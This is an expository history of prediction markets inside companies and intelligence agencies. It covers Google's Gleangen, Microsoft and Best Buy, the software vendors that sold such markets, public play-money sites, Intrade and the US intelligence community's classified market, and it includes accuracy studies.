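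Gleangen was again a double auction in play money, on Varian's advice, but it hid the mechanics from users. *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud* (Schwarz and Taylor, 2021) describes how it worked. Users could click to say the current forecast was too high or too low, or could give a range and a level of confidence. The software read the range as a pair of prices and the confidence as the size of the order. Somebody who put the chance of an office reopening by June at 40–60% was offering to buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.60. People with a good record could place larger orders, which gave them more influence on the price.

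Anyone could propose a question, and moderators rewrote the vague ones. Like Prophit's founders, Schwarz seeded the site with entertaining questions to attract users. The rankings were better than Prophit's, at least in Prophit's later years. A former employee, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, remembered that Prophit had reset its rankings every quarter and given gift certificates to those at the top. Prizes for the top traders encouraged long shots, so traders might leave a price at 0.70 even when they knew it should be close to 1, because buying at that price could gain them only 43%. Gleangen kept monthly and quarterly rankings but added permanent ones by subject, so people could build reputations, for example as the best forecaster of Google's experimental projects. The person who described this system in reply admitted that it still rewarded risky bets to some extent.

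By late 2022 about 15,000 people had placed a bet on Gleangen, ten times as many as on Prophit, and more than 1,000 traded each month. But Google had grown so much that 15,000 was only 8% of its staff, compared with about 20% for Prophit's first three years. On those figures, about one employee in 190 traded in a given month. That is still many traders for a company market, but they were spread over a great many questions. In a later sample of markets on outside events, the typical one had about 100 predictions, some presumably from the same people. Atanasov and colleagues found that double auctions perform poorly at such numbers, so Gleangen might have forecast better with a market maker.

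The evidence on Gleangen's accuracy is limited. Schwarz and Taylor published a calibration chart for the first 200 yes/no questions, covering prices from six months to one week before the answer was known, and judged the market "fairly accurate". They did not compare it with any other forecast, and Alexander found the chart so poorly labelled that he could not tell whether traders were overconfident or underconfident. Schwarz later wrote that he had found the same optimism bias there that Cowgill had found at Prophit.

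Much of this depended on Schwarz's spare time. Over 18 months he wrote and resolved more than a thousand markets, ran a mailing list and social events, and spent a weekend hanging flyers in the bathrooms of Google's Californian offices. He recruited more than 20 volunteers to run the site and its contests. The policy that had produced Prophit still nominally allowed him and the volunteers to spend a day a week on the site, but none of his three managers in that period agreed to this, and neither did any of the volunteers' managers. Gleangen became his full-time job only in early 2022.

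Alexander's contacts at Google told him that employees' most popular use of the market was working out when they would have to return to the office, and that a few people consulted it for other career decisions. They saw no evidence that executives paid it much attention. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion, who appeared to work at Google, described a small group of enthusiasts and a large majority of casual users who treated the market much like the company's internal site for sharing jokes. Alexander did not name his contacts and the commenter used a pseudonym, but Schwarz's account largely agrees with theirs.

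### Forecasting demand for data centres

Schwarz offered trials to one division after another, including Nest, which makes household devices, and the Quantum Computing team. Most managers were friendly, but few would commit staff or money.

Schwarz's most promising customers were in supply chain forecasting, where he worked. Google buys computers, power and land for its data centres according to forecasts of how much computing it will need. Forecasting too much can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and forecasting too little can leave products such as its advertising system short of computing. Schwarz proposed using Gleangen to supplement the official forecasts. Most of the managers responsible agreed that this would make the forecasts more accurate, but they did not adopt it.

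The planners' forecasts passed through many teams and hundreds of people, and senior management judged the process on qualities other than accuracy. It had to be transparent and adjustable, someone had to be accountable for it, and it had to feed into other systems. A market does most of this poorly. If the forecast for next year jumps by 8%, a planner can name the assumption behind the change and revise it if it turns out to be wrong, whereas a market price can jump by 8% with no such explanation and nobody in particular responsible. A manager who adopted the market would have gained little from a smaller error and would have been blamed for any disruption.

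The official forecast also settled disputes about who got what. Suppose demand for computing across Google's products is 100 units and the company can supply only 80. The planners' figure of 80 then includes a decision about which products go without. A market on demand might correctly forecast 100 but not help managers make that decision, which they found the hardest part of the job. Hewlett-Packard had a similar difficulty, because its sales forecasts also set quotas and pay.

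No measurement shows that the managers were acting selfishly at Google's expense. Nobody ran Gleangen alongside the official forecasts long enough to learn how much accuracy it would add, and a one-tenth reduction in error, like the one at Hewlett-Packard, might not have justified disrupting a system that hundreds of people relied on. Schwarz blamed himself more than the managers. He had offered them accuracy without finding out what else they needed, although Cowgill had told him to treat them as clients.

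### The language-model contest

The second case concerned language models, which would soon become one of the top concerns of Google's executives. Schwarz had read OpenAI's report on its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and by early 2022 he thought that developing such models well was the most important challenge Google faced. He met the leaders of the teams behind LaMDA, Google's own model, and together they wrote markets on technical milestones and on when language models would appear in Google's products. They got money for prizes and opened the LLM Forecasting Contest.

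About half a year later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google's top executives scrambled to respond. Schwarz wrote that employees who worked on language models, or had used LaMDA internally, were much less surprised than management. People recommend company markets for this situation, in which staff know something that executives don't. But participants in the contest had forecast whether Google would put a language model into Gmail by spring 2023, and how many parameters (a rough measure of size) the next LaMDA would have. The executives would have wanted the same forecasts about competitors' products, Microsoft's Outlook and OpenAI's next GPT.

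Schwarz concluded that a company should use its market to forecast what its competitors will do. Employees don't lose face when the forecast is bad for a rival, and they can't hide data or drag out a project to win a bet. Executives can use the forecasts to prepare for a rival's plans, even though they can't change them. Google had already tried this in 2005, when Prophit ran questions about Apple. The mistake in 2022 seems to have been the choice of client. Schwarz followed Cowgill's advice this time and asked the people concerned what they wanted to forecast, but he asked the teams building LaMDA, who were naturally interested in their own work.

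Better questions might not have changed much. Google's staff have inside knowledge of Gmail but get most of what they know about Outlook from the press. On questions about rivals, a company market therefore loses its main advantage over a public one, except for what its engineers can infer from having built similar technology. Such inferences might have helped in 2022, because LaMDA's builders knew what a good chatbot could do. But ChatGPT was a shock largely because so many people wanted to use it, which a correct forecast of the next GPT's size would not have revealed.

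Schwarz left Google in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, to become chief technology officer of Metaculus, so his description of the scramble is probably second-hand. His view that executives might have consulted Gleangen about OpenAI is a guess, and he calls it only "conceivable".

### Does Gleangen still run?

Shortly after the contest began, Gleangen became part of Google's Behavioral Economics team, which gave it the staff that Prophit had lacked when its founder left. In August 2024, according to Schwarz, the team was still trying to make Gleangen useful to senior management.

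The most detailed description of Gleangen since Schwarz's departure is *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, a June 2024 paper by Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues, some of whom were Google staff. They reported more than 2,000 traders, far fewer than Schwarz's 15,000, probably because he counted everyone who had ever placed a bet. Five of Gleangen's nine categories covered events inside Google. The researchers set those aside and compared the traders with PaLM 2, a Google language model, on 692 resolved questions from the other four (Covid-19, finance, the technology industry and miscellaneous). PaLM 2 did not consistently match the traders, partly because it tended to predict that most things would not happen.

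This gave Gleangen a new purpose as a benchmark for AI forecasters, though the result is now dated. In an interview from around the middle of 2026, Schwarz, who now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, said that several AI systems had overtaken the median human superforecaster on ForecastBench, a public leaderboard (transcript in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*). If that is so, Google has little reason to ask its staff about interest rates. The same reasoning does not apply to the five internal categories, which Pratt and colleagues left out because a public model has no access to Google's project plans.

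Gleangen was probably still running in 2026. At the end of 2025, the newsletter The Deep View cited a report in The Information that Google and Anthropic each had an internal market where employees bet play money on matters such as when a team would finish a project. Schwarz called Gleangen Google's "current" market in his spring 2026 essay for Asterisk and said in the later interview that it was "currently running". But he had left Google more than three years earlier, and neither he nor The Deep View gave figures for its use.

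He has become less enthusiastic about prediction markets. Clara Collier asked him in 2026 whether the benefits of public prediction markets justified the gambling and insider trading. He replied, in her *Behind the scenes*, that he increasingly thought they did not, because people could get good forecasts by asking an AI system directly. He has a commercial interest in that answer, and he once had a personal interest in Gleangen's success. His account of Gleangen is so unflattering that it is more credible. He describes no case in which a manager at Google changed a plan because of one of its prices.

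## Other company markets, software vendors and public play-money sites

Google's markets were unusually large, but the economist Koleman Strumpf wrote in *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (2009), a journal issue he edited, that over a hundred companies had run prediction markets in about a decade. They ranged from some of the world's largest to firms with a handful of employees. He published no list, and his count treats a company that ran one market for a month the same as Google. But he had organised a conference for people who ran these markets, so he was well placed to make an estimate.

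### Counting the companies

Cowgill and Zitzewitz named 35 organisations with prediction markets besides Google, Ford and Koch, including Boeing, General Mills, Sony, NASA and the maker of WD-40. They relied on public comments and interviews and left some cases out, so the true number was higher. Of the 28 whose trading mechanism they recorded, 25 used a market maker. The other three, Hewlett-Packard, Nokia and Siemens, used a double auction, as Google did.

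The list does not show when each market ran, or whether it was still open in 2013. Other lists have the same gap. Business 2.0 (2006) named Best Buy, Corning, General Electric, Google and Microsoft as companies that had begun trying markets, and INFORMS (2011) named Google, Best Buy, Motorola and Corning as users. Google's first market closed in 2011. In 2021, Yagudin and colleagues listed more than two dozen companies, but they took most of the names from Cowgill and Zitzewitz and found that most had used markets only briefly. Companies stay on these lists after their markets close, so the lists can only grow.

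No survey seems to have tracked the number of company prediction markets over the years. In 2009, when interest in them was high, McKinsey Quarterly's *How companies are benefiting from Web 2.0* reported the answers of nearly 1,700 executives. Their top aim in dealing with suppliers and partners was to tap expert knowledge, but few used prediction markets to do so. The article gives no figure for markets among a company's own staff.

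Microsoft and Best Buy are among the better-documented cases, because the employees who ran their markets spoke at Strumpf's conference in November 2007.

### Microsoft: accurate on schedules, and unwelcome

Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research started the company's first market in 2003. In August 2004 a manager whose team was building testing software for Microsoft's own programmers asked him for help. The software was due in November, and the manager wanted to know when his team would really finish. According to *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007), Proebsting offered six outcomes: before November, each month from November to February, and later than February. He gave every trader $50 to bet with, and he invited the development team, other developers, managers of related teams and the programmers waiting for the software.

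In 2006 a second system, PredictionPoint, replaced the first. The old website had looked like a text-only stock exchange, while PredictionPoint let people bet by moving a slider, without signing in. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), a presentation by the employee who ran PredictionPoint, lists about 28 markets in nine parts of the company. Twelve were on project schedules, and the others covered subjects such as retail sales, bug counts and hiring progress.

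Berg called the schedule markets "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". He wrote that the outcome with the highest price usually happened, and when it didn't, one of the neighbouring outcomes usually did. Counting neighbouring outcomes is a loose standard, because in a market with six outcomes, someone who picks one of the middle four at random has a 50% chance of meeting it. Berg also acknowledged that he had too little data for proper scoring, and often no official forecast to compare with the market's.

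Even so, Microsoft's experience differs from Google's, where traders were far too optimistic about deadlines. One reason may be that Proebsting's 2004 market included the software's future users, who had no stake in seeming optimistic. Another may be that traders could bet on dates several months past the deadline, which may have prompted them to think about how late the project would be.

Berg set out what helped and hindered markets on each kind of subject:

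| Subject | What helped | What got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Financial results | Clear outcomes and an official forecast to compare with | Traders often knew little beyond the official forecast, and the finance staff had reporting rules and routines to protect |
| Sales | Different departments held different pieces of knowledge, and sales staff like to compete | Sales staff already had guessing games of their own, and a better forecast did not sell anything |
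| Project schedules | Official dates were usually wrong, and people were keen to trade | Managers regarded the date as theirs to control, and everyone could see bad news before managers had a plan |
| Outside events | Many people were interested | News of the market could leak, and traders often knew least about the events that mattered most |

The markets that worked best caused the most trouble. Some managers felt that the schedule markets undermined them, and somebody shut one market down before its closing date. Prices could also be of no use to managers, who weren't interested if a project was on time and had no time to look if it was late. Berg tried to introduce markets on uncontroversial questions, but those tended to attract few traders.

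Most groups found their market an interesting experiment, but the early adopters did not make it part of their business. Berg reported that paying for prizes had never been an issue, and he concluded that a market needs a patron senior enough to keep it open when middle managers object. He also thought that examples of a division improving its business with a market would be more persuasive than more trials. His presentation, given after four years of markets, contains no such example.

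In his conference comments on the presentation, *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), Robin Hanson called the combination of a big success on schedules and low interest "striking". He proposed listing the theories that could explain it, working out where their predictions differed and checking them against a set of cases. A commenter on his blog post *Grounded Visionaries* later wrote, similarly, that Microsoft's market worked but failed to catch on. It is unclear when PredictionPoint closed, but Berg and Proebsting were still publishing advice based on it in 2009.

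### Best Buy: a market to hear from the shops

Best Buy, an American electronics chain, wanted a market for a different reason. Its senior managers worried that they were hearing less from staff as the company grew. Keller (2007), who presented the project at the conference, said it began in 2005 by simply collecting employees' guesses. In one case their combined guess was more accurate than the company's forecast. In another it was 99.9% accurate four months before the holiday season. Luck must have played some part in a result that close, but it evidently impressed people, and the organisers switched to a market in 2006.

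The first pilot had just over 100 traders at head office. The second, in spring 2007, added managers from the company's shops in the upper Midwest. Of the 196 people who registered, 159 traded. The roughly 50 contracts included ones on revenue, gift-card sales, customer satisfaction scores and reviews of the iPhone, along with sports and television to keep people coming back. A typical contract attracted 36 traders, more than any of Hewlett-Packard's sales markets did.

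Shop managers and head office staff were almost equal in number, but head office made 72% of the 10,300 trades, and one person there made 1,213. Shop managers also stopped trading sooner. This was a poor sign for a market meant to carry knowledge from the shops to head office. In a survey afterwards, 75% of respondents called the market fun or interesting, and 42% said it was easy to understand.

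Keller gave four examples of what the prices had shown. The most useful was a contract on whether Best Buy would announce on schedule the opening of a shop in Shanghai. Its price fell before the official status reports showed a problem. Traders were more optimistic than the official forecast about gift-card sales around Father's Day, and sales beat the forecast by $5 million. A third contract was on whether a product team would meet its October revenue forecast. Its price plunged as soon as trading opened, two days after the forecast became final. Keller did not say whether the team met the forecast.

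The fourth example was less impressive. Traders put the chance that executives would mention "lifestyle groups" on a call with analysts at about 80%, and the price fell almost to zero during the call as nobody used the phrase, which anyone listening would also have noticed. Keller chose the four examples from roughly 50 contracts while preparing a company-wide launch, so they show what the market could do at its best but are weak evidence of how often it did so.

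Best Buy opened the market to all head-office staff in November 2007, and more quietly to its American shops. By then the project had grown from a volunteer effort to the equivalent of one and a half full-time jobs, more than Google's Prophit ever had. Keller hoped that tens of thousands of employees would trade and that senior managers would use the prices in decisions. But the organisers still had to find "lead customers", executives who would consult the market when making decisions. Legal worries also threatened to limit who could trade and on what.

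The market lasted long enough for INFORMS to name Best Buy as a user in 2011. The *Best Buy* chapter of the book *Oracles* quotes Bradley Anderson, the chief executive who had praised ideas from the shop floor, but by then he had left the job. It is unclear when trading stopped. There is no public record of the company moving the Shanghai date or changing an order because of a market price, although the Shanghai example is the kind of warning the organisers had wanted.

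### The companies that sold markets

Microsoft and Google wrote their own software, while most other companies bought or rented it. The four most notable small vendors were NewsFutures, Inkling, Consensus Point and Crowdcast.

NewsFutures, the play-money site in the football comparison, also sold markets to companies. It later became Lumenogic, which specialised in contests between ideas. It ran an "Idea Pageant" for the hotel group InterContinental, in which employees submitted suggestions anonymously. Each participant received ten green tokens to place on good ideas and three red ones for bad ideas. According to *Corporate prediction markets* (Roche, 2017), a survey of the vendors then in business, Lumenogic had many large clients and also worked for the US Air Force.

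No future event decides who was right in a contest like this, so it is not a prediction market in the usual sense. General Electric, Motorola and the small software firm Rite-Solutions ran markets with the same difficulty, and paid out contracts according to the market's own final price, as Ford did with its later features markets. In his introduction to the 2009 issue, Strumpf noted that idea markets close before the company has tried any of the ideas, so nobody can check which was best. Employees who submitted an idea also have a reason to push up its price.

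Idea markets did, however, appeal to vendors. Strumpf expected middle managers to object to them less than to forecasts, presumably because a list of promising ideas does not contradict anyone's plan. They also solve a problem that clients can see. Motorola, for example, asked its staff for suggestions and received 15,000, more than its review board could handle.

Consensus Point used the Motorola story to advertise its software. Hanson was its chief scientist, it raised almost $6 million, and its clients included General Electric and Best Buy. Its engineers argued for Hanson's market maker on practical grounds, and one of them, Ken Kittlitz, reported at least ten times as many trades in markets that used it as in markets without it. But Roche found that by 2017 the company seemed to have moved towards market research, in which customers as well as employees bet on which new products will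 succeed. He could not establish who its clients were at that point, and its later history is unclear.

Inkling, which supplied Ford and Koch, came closest to selling ordinary prediction markets as a product. Its co-founder Adam Siegel and his colleagues had spent ten years as consultants to large companies, where they saw managers hiding bad news. In the 2009 issue, Siegel described a typical case at an energy company, where a project to install Windows Vista for 10,000 people was late and over budget. The three vice-presidents responsible didn't know how badly it was going, and the project manager could not tell them without endangering his career.

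Inkling's clients also included Johnson & Johnson, Chevron and Cisco. Its largest market was a public one that it ran for CNN during the 2008 US election campaign, where more than 55,000 people made almost three million trades. By the time of his article, Siegel had seen over 1,000 marketplaces on the company's software. He wrote that 65% to 75% of invited employees usually signed up, but most of them traded only a few times a month or less.

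Siegel described Inkling's markets as an early-warning system and did not sell them mainly on accuracy. He argued that managers could benefit from knowing what employees believed even if their predictions were wrong. This made Inkling easier to sell to managers who cared about morale or office politics, but it also made the benefit nearly impossible to measure, since a wrong forecast could count as a success.

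Two clients answered Siegel's questions for the article. Cisco said the markets gave it a sense of what was likely and that there was "a ton of momentum", but it mentioned no decision. An unnamed consumer-goods company had needed about a year to overcome its managers' resistance. It was still assessing the financial benefit but had noticed that sales staff were learning more about its technology.

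In 2015 Siegel founded Cultivate Labs with the programmer Ben Roesch. Roche thought it was the most promising vendor. Its software was easy to try, and its case studies included an oil company. By 2021, Yagudin and colleagues listed Cultivate as a supplier of forecasting competitions. It has also provided a forecasting platform to the British government, so its business no longer depends only on companies that want prediction markets on their own deadlines.

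Crowdcast, which began as Xpree, was selling to Hallmark and Hershey's in 2010. That September it ran a market for a large American carmaker that normally tested new designs on groups of buyers in expensive "car clinics". Engineers and factory supervisors bet on what the clinic would find, according to Fortune. The market resembled Ford's features market, which ran on Inkling's software the same year. It is unclear what later happened to Crowdcast.

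### Charging for a gain that nobody can see

These firms had well-known clients, a mechanism that worked and a decade of favourable press, yet none is known to have become a large business. Yagudin and colleagues suggested this was partly because a company might not notice if a market made its decisions 20% better.

Suppose a firm decides on 20 new products a year and gets 12 right on average, and a vendor's markets would raise that average to 13. Luck alone makes the number of correct decisions vary by about two from year to year, so the client can't tell whether the markets helped. It would take roughly 600 decisions, or 30 years, to be reasonably sure. The extra correct decision may be worth millions, but the vendor can only charge for the gain the client believes in.

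The costs are easier to see. If 20 employees each spend one to four hours on a market, and their time is worth $50 to $500 an hour, the market costs between $1,000 and $40,000, not counting software or prizes. Siegel told clients to expect one or two people to spend 8 to 12 hours a week running a marketplace for the first three months, and 2 to 4 hours a week after that.

Berg's experience shows why it was difficult to prove a market's value by running it beside the official forecast and comparing the errors. Groups that already had a forecast usually saw no need for a better one. Groups without one were more willing to try a market, but the vendor then had no forecast to compare it with, and the groups weren't sure what to do with the result.

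Companies do pay for other kinds of predictions. Yagudin and colleagues pointed to People.ai, a sales-forecasting firm that raised $100 million at a valuation of $1.1 billion. Such a firm predicts one kind of quantity for many clients. It learns from all their data, and each further prediction costs it almost nothing. Clients can also check its record more easily because they get many forecasts of the same kind. An internal market needs a carefully written question and some working time from a group of informed employees for every forecast.

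This helps explain why the vendors turned to consulting. A client can see what it gets from a workshop, a training course or a ranked list of ideas. As far as Roche could tell, in 2017 Consensus Point, Cultivate and Lumenogic all made their money from consulting, and nobody was selling a market that a company could simply sign up for and run. Good Judgment, which grew out of the forecasting tournament for US intelligence, has also relied on selling training.

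### Sites open to the public

Public sites avoid several of these problems. They don't need a manager's permission, anyone interested can take part, and their questions don't threaten anyone's project. But someone still has to pay for the servers and the people who write and resolve the questions, and a play-money site can't take a commission on trades as a betting exchange does.

| Site | Opened | Who has paid for it | Latest known state |
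|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Exchange | 1994 | Mostly volunteers, with their time | Ran for many years; present state unclear |
| Hollywood Stock Exchange | 1996 | Investors, then the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald | Still open in the mid-2020s |
| Hubdub | 2008 | Investors | Closed after its founders started FanDuel |
| Hypermind | 2014 | Its founder's business and institutional clients | Running in July 2026 |
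| Metaculus | 2015 | Grants and paid tournaments | Active in 2025 |
| Manifold | 2022 | Grants, investors and users who buy play money | Back to play money alone in 2025 |

The Foresight Exchange grew out of Hanson's proposal for betting on scientific and social questions. It was run from Canada by volunteers, including Kittlitz, who later helped build Consensus Point. The exchange cost little enough to run that enthusiasts could keep it going without much income, but it never attracted a large public.

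The Hollywood Stock Exchange had a clearer commercial purpose, because film studios might pay to know which films the public expected to succeed. Cantor Fitzgerald bought it in 2001 and later tried to open a real-money market in box-office takings. The CFTC approved the plan in June 2010, but film studios had lobbied against it, and the Dodd-Frank Act banned trading in box-office futures a few weeks later. The ban did not cover the play-money game, which continued.

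Hubdub, an Edinburgh company, let people bet play money on news stories, but its business stayed small. In 2009 its founders, including Nigel and Lesley Eccles, launched FanDuel, where people paid to enter fantasy-sports contests and could win cash, and they soon gave up Hubdub's news game. FanDuel became one of the largest sports-betting companies in the United States, and at the end of 2025 it also began to offer real-money contracts on events.

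Hypermind survives on a much smaller scale, and institutions pay it for special projects. About a year before Covid-19 appeared, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security hired it to run a prediction poll on outbreaks of infectious disease. Some 500 public-health professionals from 88 countries and dozens of Hypermind's best forecasters competed for a few thousand dollars in total prizes. Tara Kirk Sell, who led the project for Johns Hopkins, told Congress that the crowd typically called outcomes about three weeks ahead. This account comes from Servan-Schreiber, who had reason to choose a flattering example, but a health research centre is a plausible customer for such forecasts. By July 2026 he had also co-founded The Forecasting Machine, which sells forecasts made by AI.

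Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, charges organisations that want questions answered. In 2021 Yagudin and colleagues put the price of a tournament or a large set of questions at $1,000 to $5,000. Even at $5,000 each, 50 tournaments a year would bring in $250,000, enough to pay only a few employees. Metaculus has therefore depended heavily on philanthropic grants, chiefly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in forecasts of catastrophic risks.

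Manifold also began with grants and investors' money, and it earned some income by selling play money to users. In September 2024 it tried to make trading more attractive with a sweepstakes system, in which some markets used a second currency that winners could exchange for cash. Kalshi and Polymarket, which had far more funding, already offered cash trading. Manifold ended the trial within about six months and went back to using only play money.

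Neither Metaculus nor Manifold had many users by the standards of those exchanges, and Schwarz reported that each had fewer monthly traders than Google's Gleangen. Public sites have nonetheless outlived most company markets. An important advantage is that they can lose a client or a grant and keep their forecasters, whereas one Microsoft group's market ended when a manager lost interest.

### Intrade, where the traders paid

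Intrade, an Irish real-money exchange and sister site of TradeSports, did not depend on patrons. Its customers traded on elections, the choice of a new pope and the capture of Saddam Hussein, and journalists quoted its prices widely. It closed in March 2013.

US customers were Intrade's great strength but also its main legal risk. In November 2012 the CFTC took action over contracts it regarded as unregulated futures, which effectively shut Americans out. Four months later Intrade stopped all trading, citing "financial irregularities". Its founder, John Delaney, had died on Mount Everest almost two years earlier. Gandel (2013), in *Why Intrade failed*, added that doubts about the site's legality had always kept some users away, which made the market worse.

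He also thought that Intrade had lost some of its reputation for accuracy. Until the ruling was announced, its traders had put the chance that the Supreme Court would strike down Barack Obama's health-care law at about 80%, but the court upheld it. One study had found that Nate Silver's statistical model predicted the 2008 presidential election better than Intrade did. A few bad forecasts don't close an exchange that earns money from trading, but Intrade also depended on regulators' tolerance and on its own careful handling of customers' deposits. Within four months it had lost the regulators' tolerance and admitted problems with its finances.

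Play-money sites are less exposed to both risks. Hypermind's users cannot withdraw their balances, so the company holds no deposits that could go missing, and regulators have had little reason to act against it. But Hypermind needs clients such as Johns Hopkins to pay for its forecasts, whereas Intrade's traders paid for theirs.

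## Prediction markets in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies make forecasts as part of their work, and a government can pay for forecasts without having to profit from them. The United States has tried for more than twenty years to get such forecasts from crowds, though its first attempt ended before anyone could trade.

### The market that never opened

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies wanted better ways to share what they knew. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental work for the US military, planned the Policy Analysis Market, where people would trade contracts on political and military events in the Middle East. Hanson helped design it. In July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan charged that the market would let people profit from terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day.

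The senators worried that someone who knew of a planned attack could buy the relevant contract and collect when the attack happened. Supporters of such markets would answer that the purchase itself is useful, because it raises the price and so alerts analysts. That helps only if somebody can tell an informed purchase from a foolish one in time; otherwise the market pays the plotter without preventing the attack. The stakes were to be small, however, and a plotter could have made far more by betting against airline shares.

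The market never opened, so it produced no evidence on accuracy, but it left officials wary of using real money. US intelligence opened its next market seven years later. That market was closed to the public and used only points.

### Points on a classified network

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market opened in 2010 on a classified network. Its sponsors were the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, and the office that sets analytic standards for the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees those agencies. Government employees and contractors with top-secret clearance could trade. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz explain in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022) that the market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest.

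The market had drawn an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, according to a presentation given in January 2018, so the final totals were probably higher. The average was about 44 forecasts per person, close to that at Google's first market, but several hundred regulars did much of the trading. Most questions stayed open for between several months and a year. The administrators resolved them using news reports by the BBC, Reuters or The Economist, or at least two independent reports, and could void a question if the answer was unclear.

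### Turning prose into probabilities

Testing whether the market forecast better than analysts meant comparing its prices with intelligence reports, which seldom contain numbers. A typical report might warn that a country is "more at risk" of violence, or that analysts "cannot rule out" a clash between two groups. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found a way to score such sentences. IARPA, one of the market's sponsors, paid for the work.

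They took 41 reports from October 2012 to May 2014, each giving the agreed view of analysts from several agencies, and drew 99 forecasts from them. They turned 71 of the forecasts into questions with exact conditions. In their invented example, a warning about fighting between two groups becomes a question about whether, before a set date, a clash will kill at least 100 people within a week. The other 28 questions kept the reports' vaguer wording. The market's administrators then posted all 99 for trading.

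Meanwhile, five experienced analysts who did not trade on the market read the reports. For each question, a reader gave four probabilities in a fixed order:

1. the reader's own forecast, before opening the report;
2. the probability that the report implied;
3. the probability that the report implied in the light of events since its publication;
4. the reader's own forecast again.

The readers had other work, so no question got answers from all five, and 16 questions got an answer from only one. Stastny and Lehner compared each answer with the market price on the day the reader gave it. Their main measure was the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so a 70% forecast of an event that happened has an error of 0.30.

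The market's average error was 0.302, compared with 0.416 for the reports as the readers understood them. The market was closer to the truth on 69 of the 99 questions.

Traders had later information than the reports, because the questions went up between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If fresh news explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay. Instead it was largest, at 0.170, when the delay was 35 days or less, and only 0.017 when the delay was more than 50 days. Allowing for recent events in the readers' third answer also cut the reports' error only to 0.394.

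The readers also disagreed widely about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations were at least 50 percentage points apart, so one reader might have taken a passage to mean 20% and another 70%. Some of the reports' error must come from prose that didn't convey a definite probability.

Both sets of forecasts were poorly calibrated:

| Probability given | Market: questions | Market: share that happened | Reports: questions | Reports: share that happened |
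|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 33 | 3% | 19 | 21% |
| 20–40% | 35 | 11% | 29 | 3% |
| 40–60% | 10 | 30% | 22 | 9% |
| 60–80% | 15 | 27% | 24 | 33% |
| 80–100% | 6 | 100% | 5 | 60% |

These counts imply that only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Giving every event an 18% chance would have produced an average error of 0.30, the same as the market's. Nobody could have known the 18% rate in advance, but anyone who remembered that most dangers in intelligence reports don't come to pass could have guessed fairly close to it. The market did add something by ranking the near-certain events at the top and the unlikely ones at the bottom, but its prices in between were much too high.

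### Were the readers fair to the reports?

David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, reanalysed the data and argued in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019) that the study had compared the market with five readers of the reports, not with the reports themselves. Each reader had written down a personal forecast a few minutes before interpreting the reports, and such a number is hard to ignore. The readers' own forecasts correlated with their interpretations at 0.52.

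Some correlation is unavoidable, because a reader who thinks a coup in a stable country is unlikely will usually be reading a report that also treats it as unlikely, and will be right to interpret it that way. Stastny and Lehner had used a different test, checking whether readers who were more worried than the others also found the report more worrying. The readers did so in 61% of cases, compared with the 50% expected if they had kept their own views out of it entirely. That suggests a modest bias, too small to explain most of the gap in accuracy.

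Mandel's other finding matters more. He scored the readers' own forecasts, and on the Brier score they were about as good as the market:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Interpretation in the light of later events | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after the report | 0.150 |

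The last figure, which looks like the best, may contain an error. Mandel reported a standard deviation of 0.355 for those scores, almost the largest possible with an average of 0.150. That would mean the readers had become nearly certain about almost everything, although their earlier forecasts were far less certain. Comparing the market with the readers' first forecasts is safer, but the result also depends on the measure. On Stastny and Lehner's simpler measure of error, those first forecasts scored 0.371, clearly worse than the market's 0.302.

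Mandel also pointed out that the traders took part by choice, picked their own questions and could update their forecasts whenever they liked, while analysts writing reports have none of these freedoms. He proposed giving the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way, but nobody appears to have done this.

It is fair to conclude that the market beat the reports as their readers would have understood them. It is unknown whether it would have beaten the same analysts if they had written down numbers. If one experienced analyst who gives a percentage does nearly as well as a market of thousands, much of the available gain might come from putting percentages in reports, without a market.

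Stastny and Lehner also found a good reason to keep writing the reports. In 37 cases, a reader moved away from the report's conclusion after reading it, and the new forecast was more accurate in 32 of them. The reports evidently contained facts and reasoning that an experienced reader could use to reach a better answer than the authors did.

### The forecasting tournament

In the same year as the market, IARPA started a research programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation. It paid several research teams to compete until 2015 at combining people's probability forecasts of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. Its volunteers came from the general public and had no access to classified information.

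Most of the project's success came from training people to avoid common errors and start from base rates, putting them in teams, and giving extra weight to its superforecasters. The polls that Atanasov and colleagues compared with play-money markets grew out of this tournament.

The project also beat the classified market, by 25–30% according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), which took the figure from an interview with Tetlock, who led the winning team. The figure compares a pooled forecast with a market price, not individual volunteers with individual intelligence analysts. The result should still have interested the agencies a good deal, because a crowd without clearances had matched or beaten a crowd with them.

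### Ten or twenty citations

The market had almost no effect on what the agencies wrote. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited it in its lifetime. That is one or two a year, or one for roughly every 10,000 to 19,000 forecasts. This is a single person's estimate, but no other evidence suggests that it is far too low. The Good Judgment Project's training material circulated among analysts, but none of the interviewees knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into a report.

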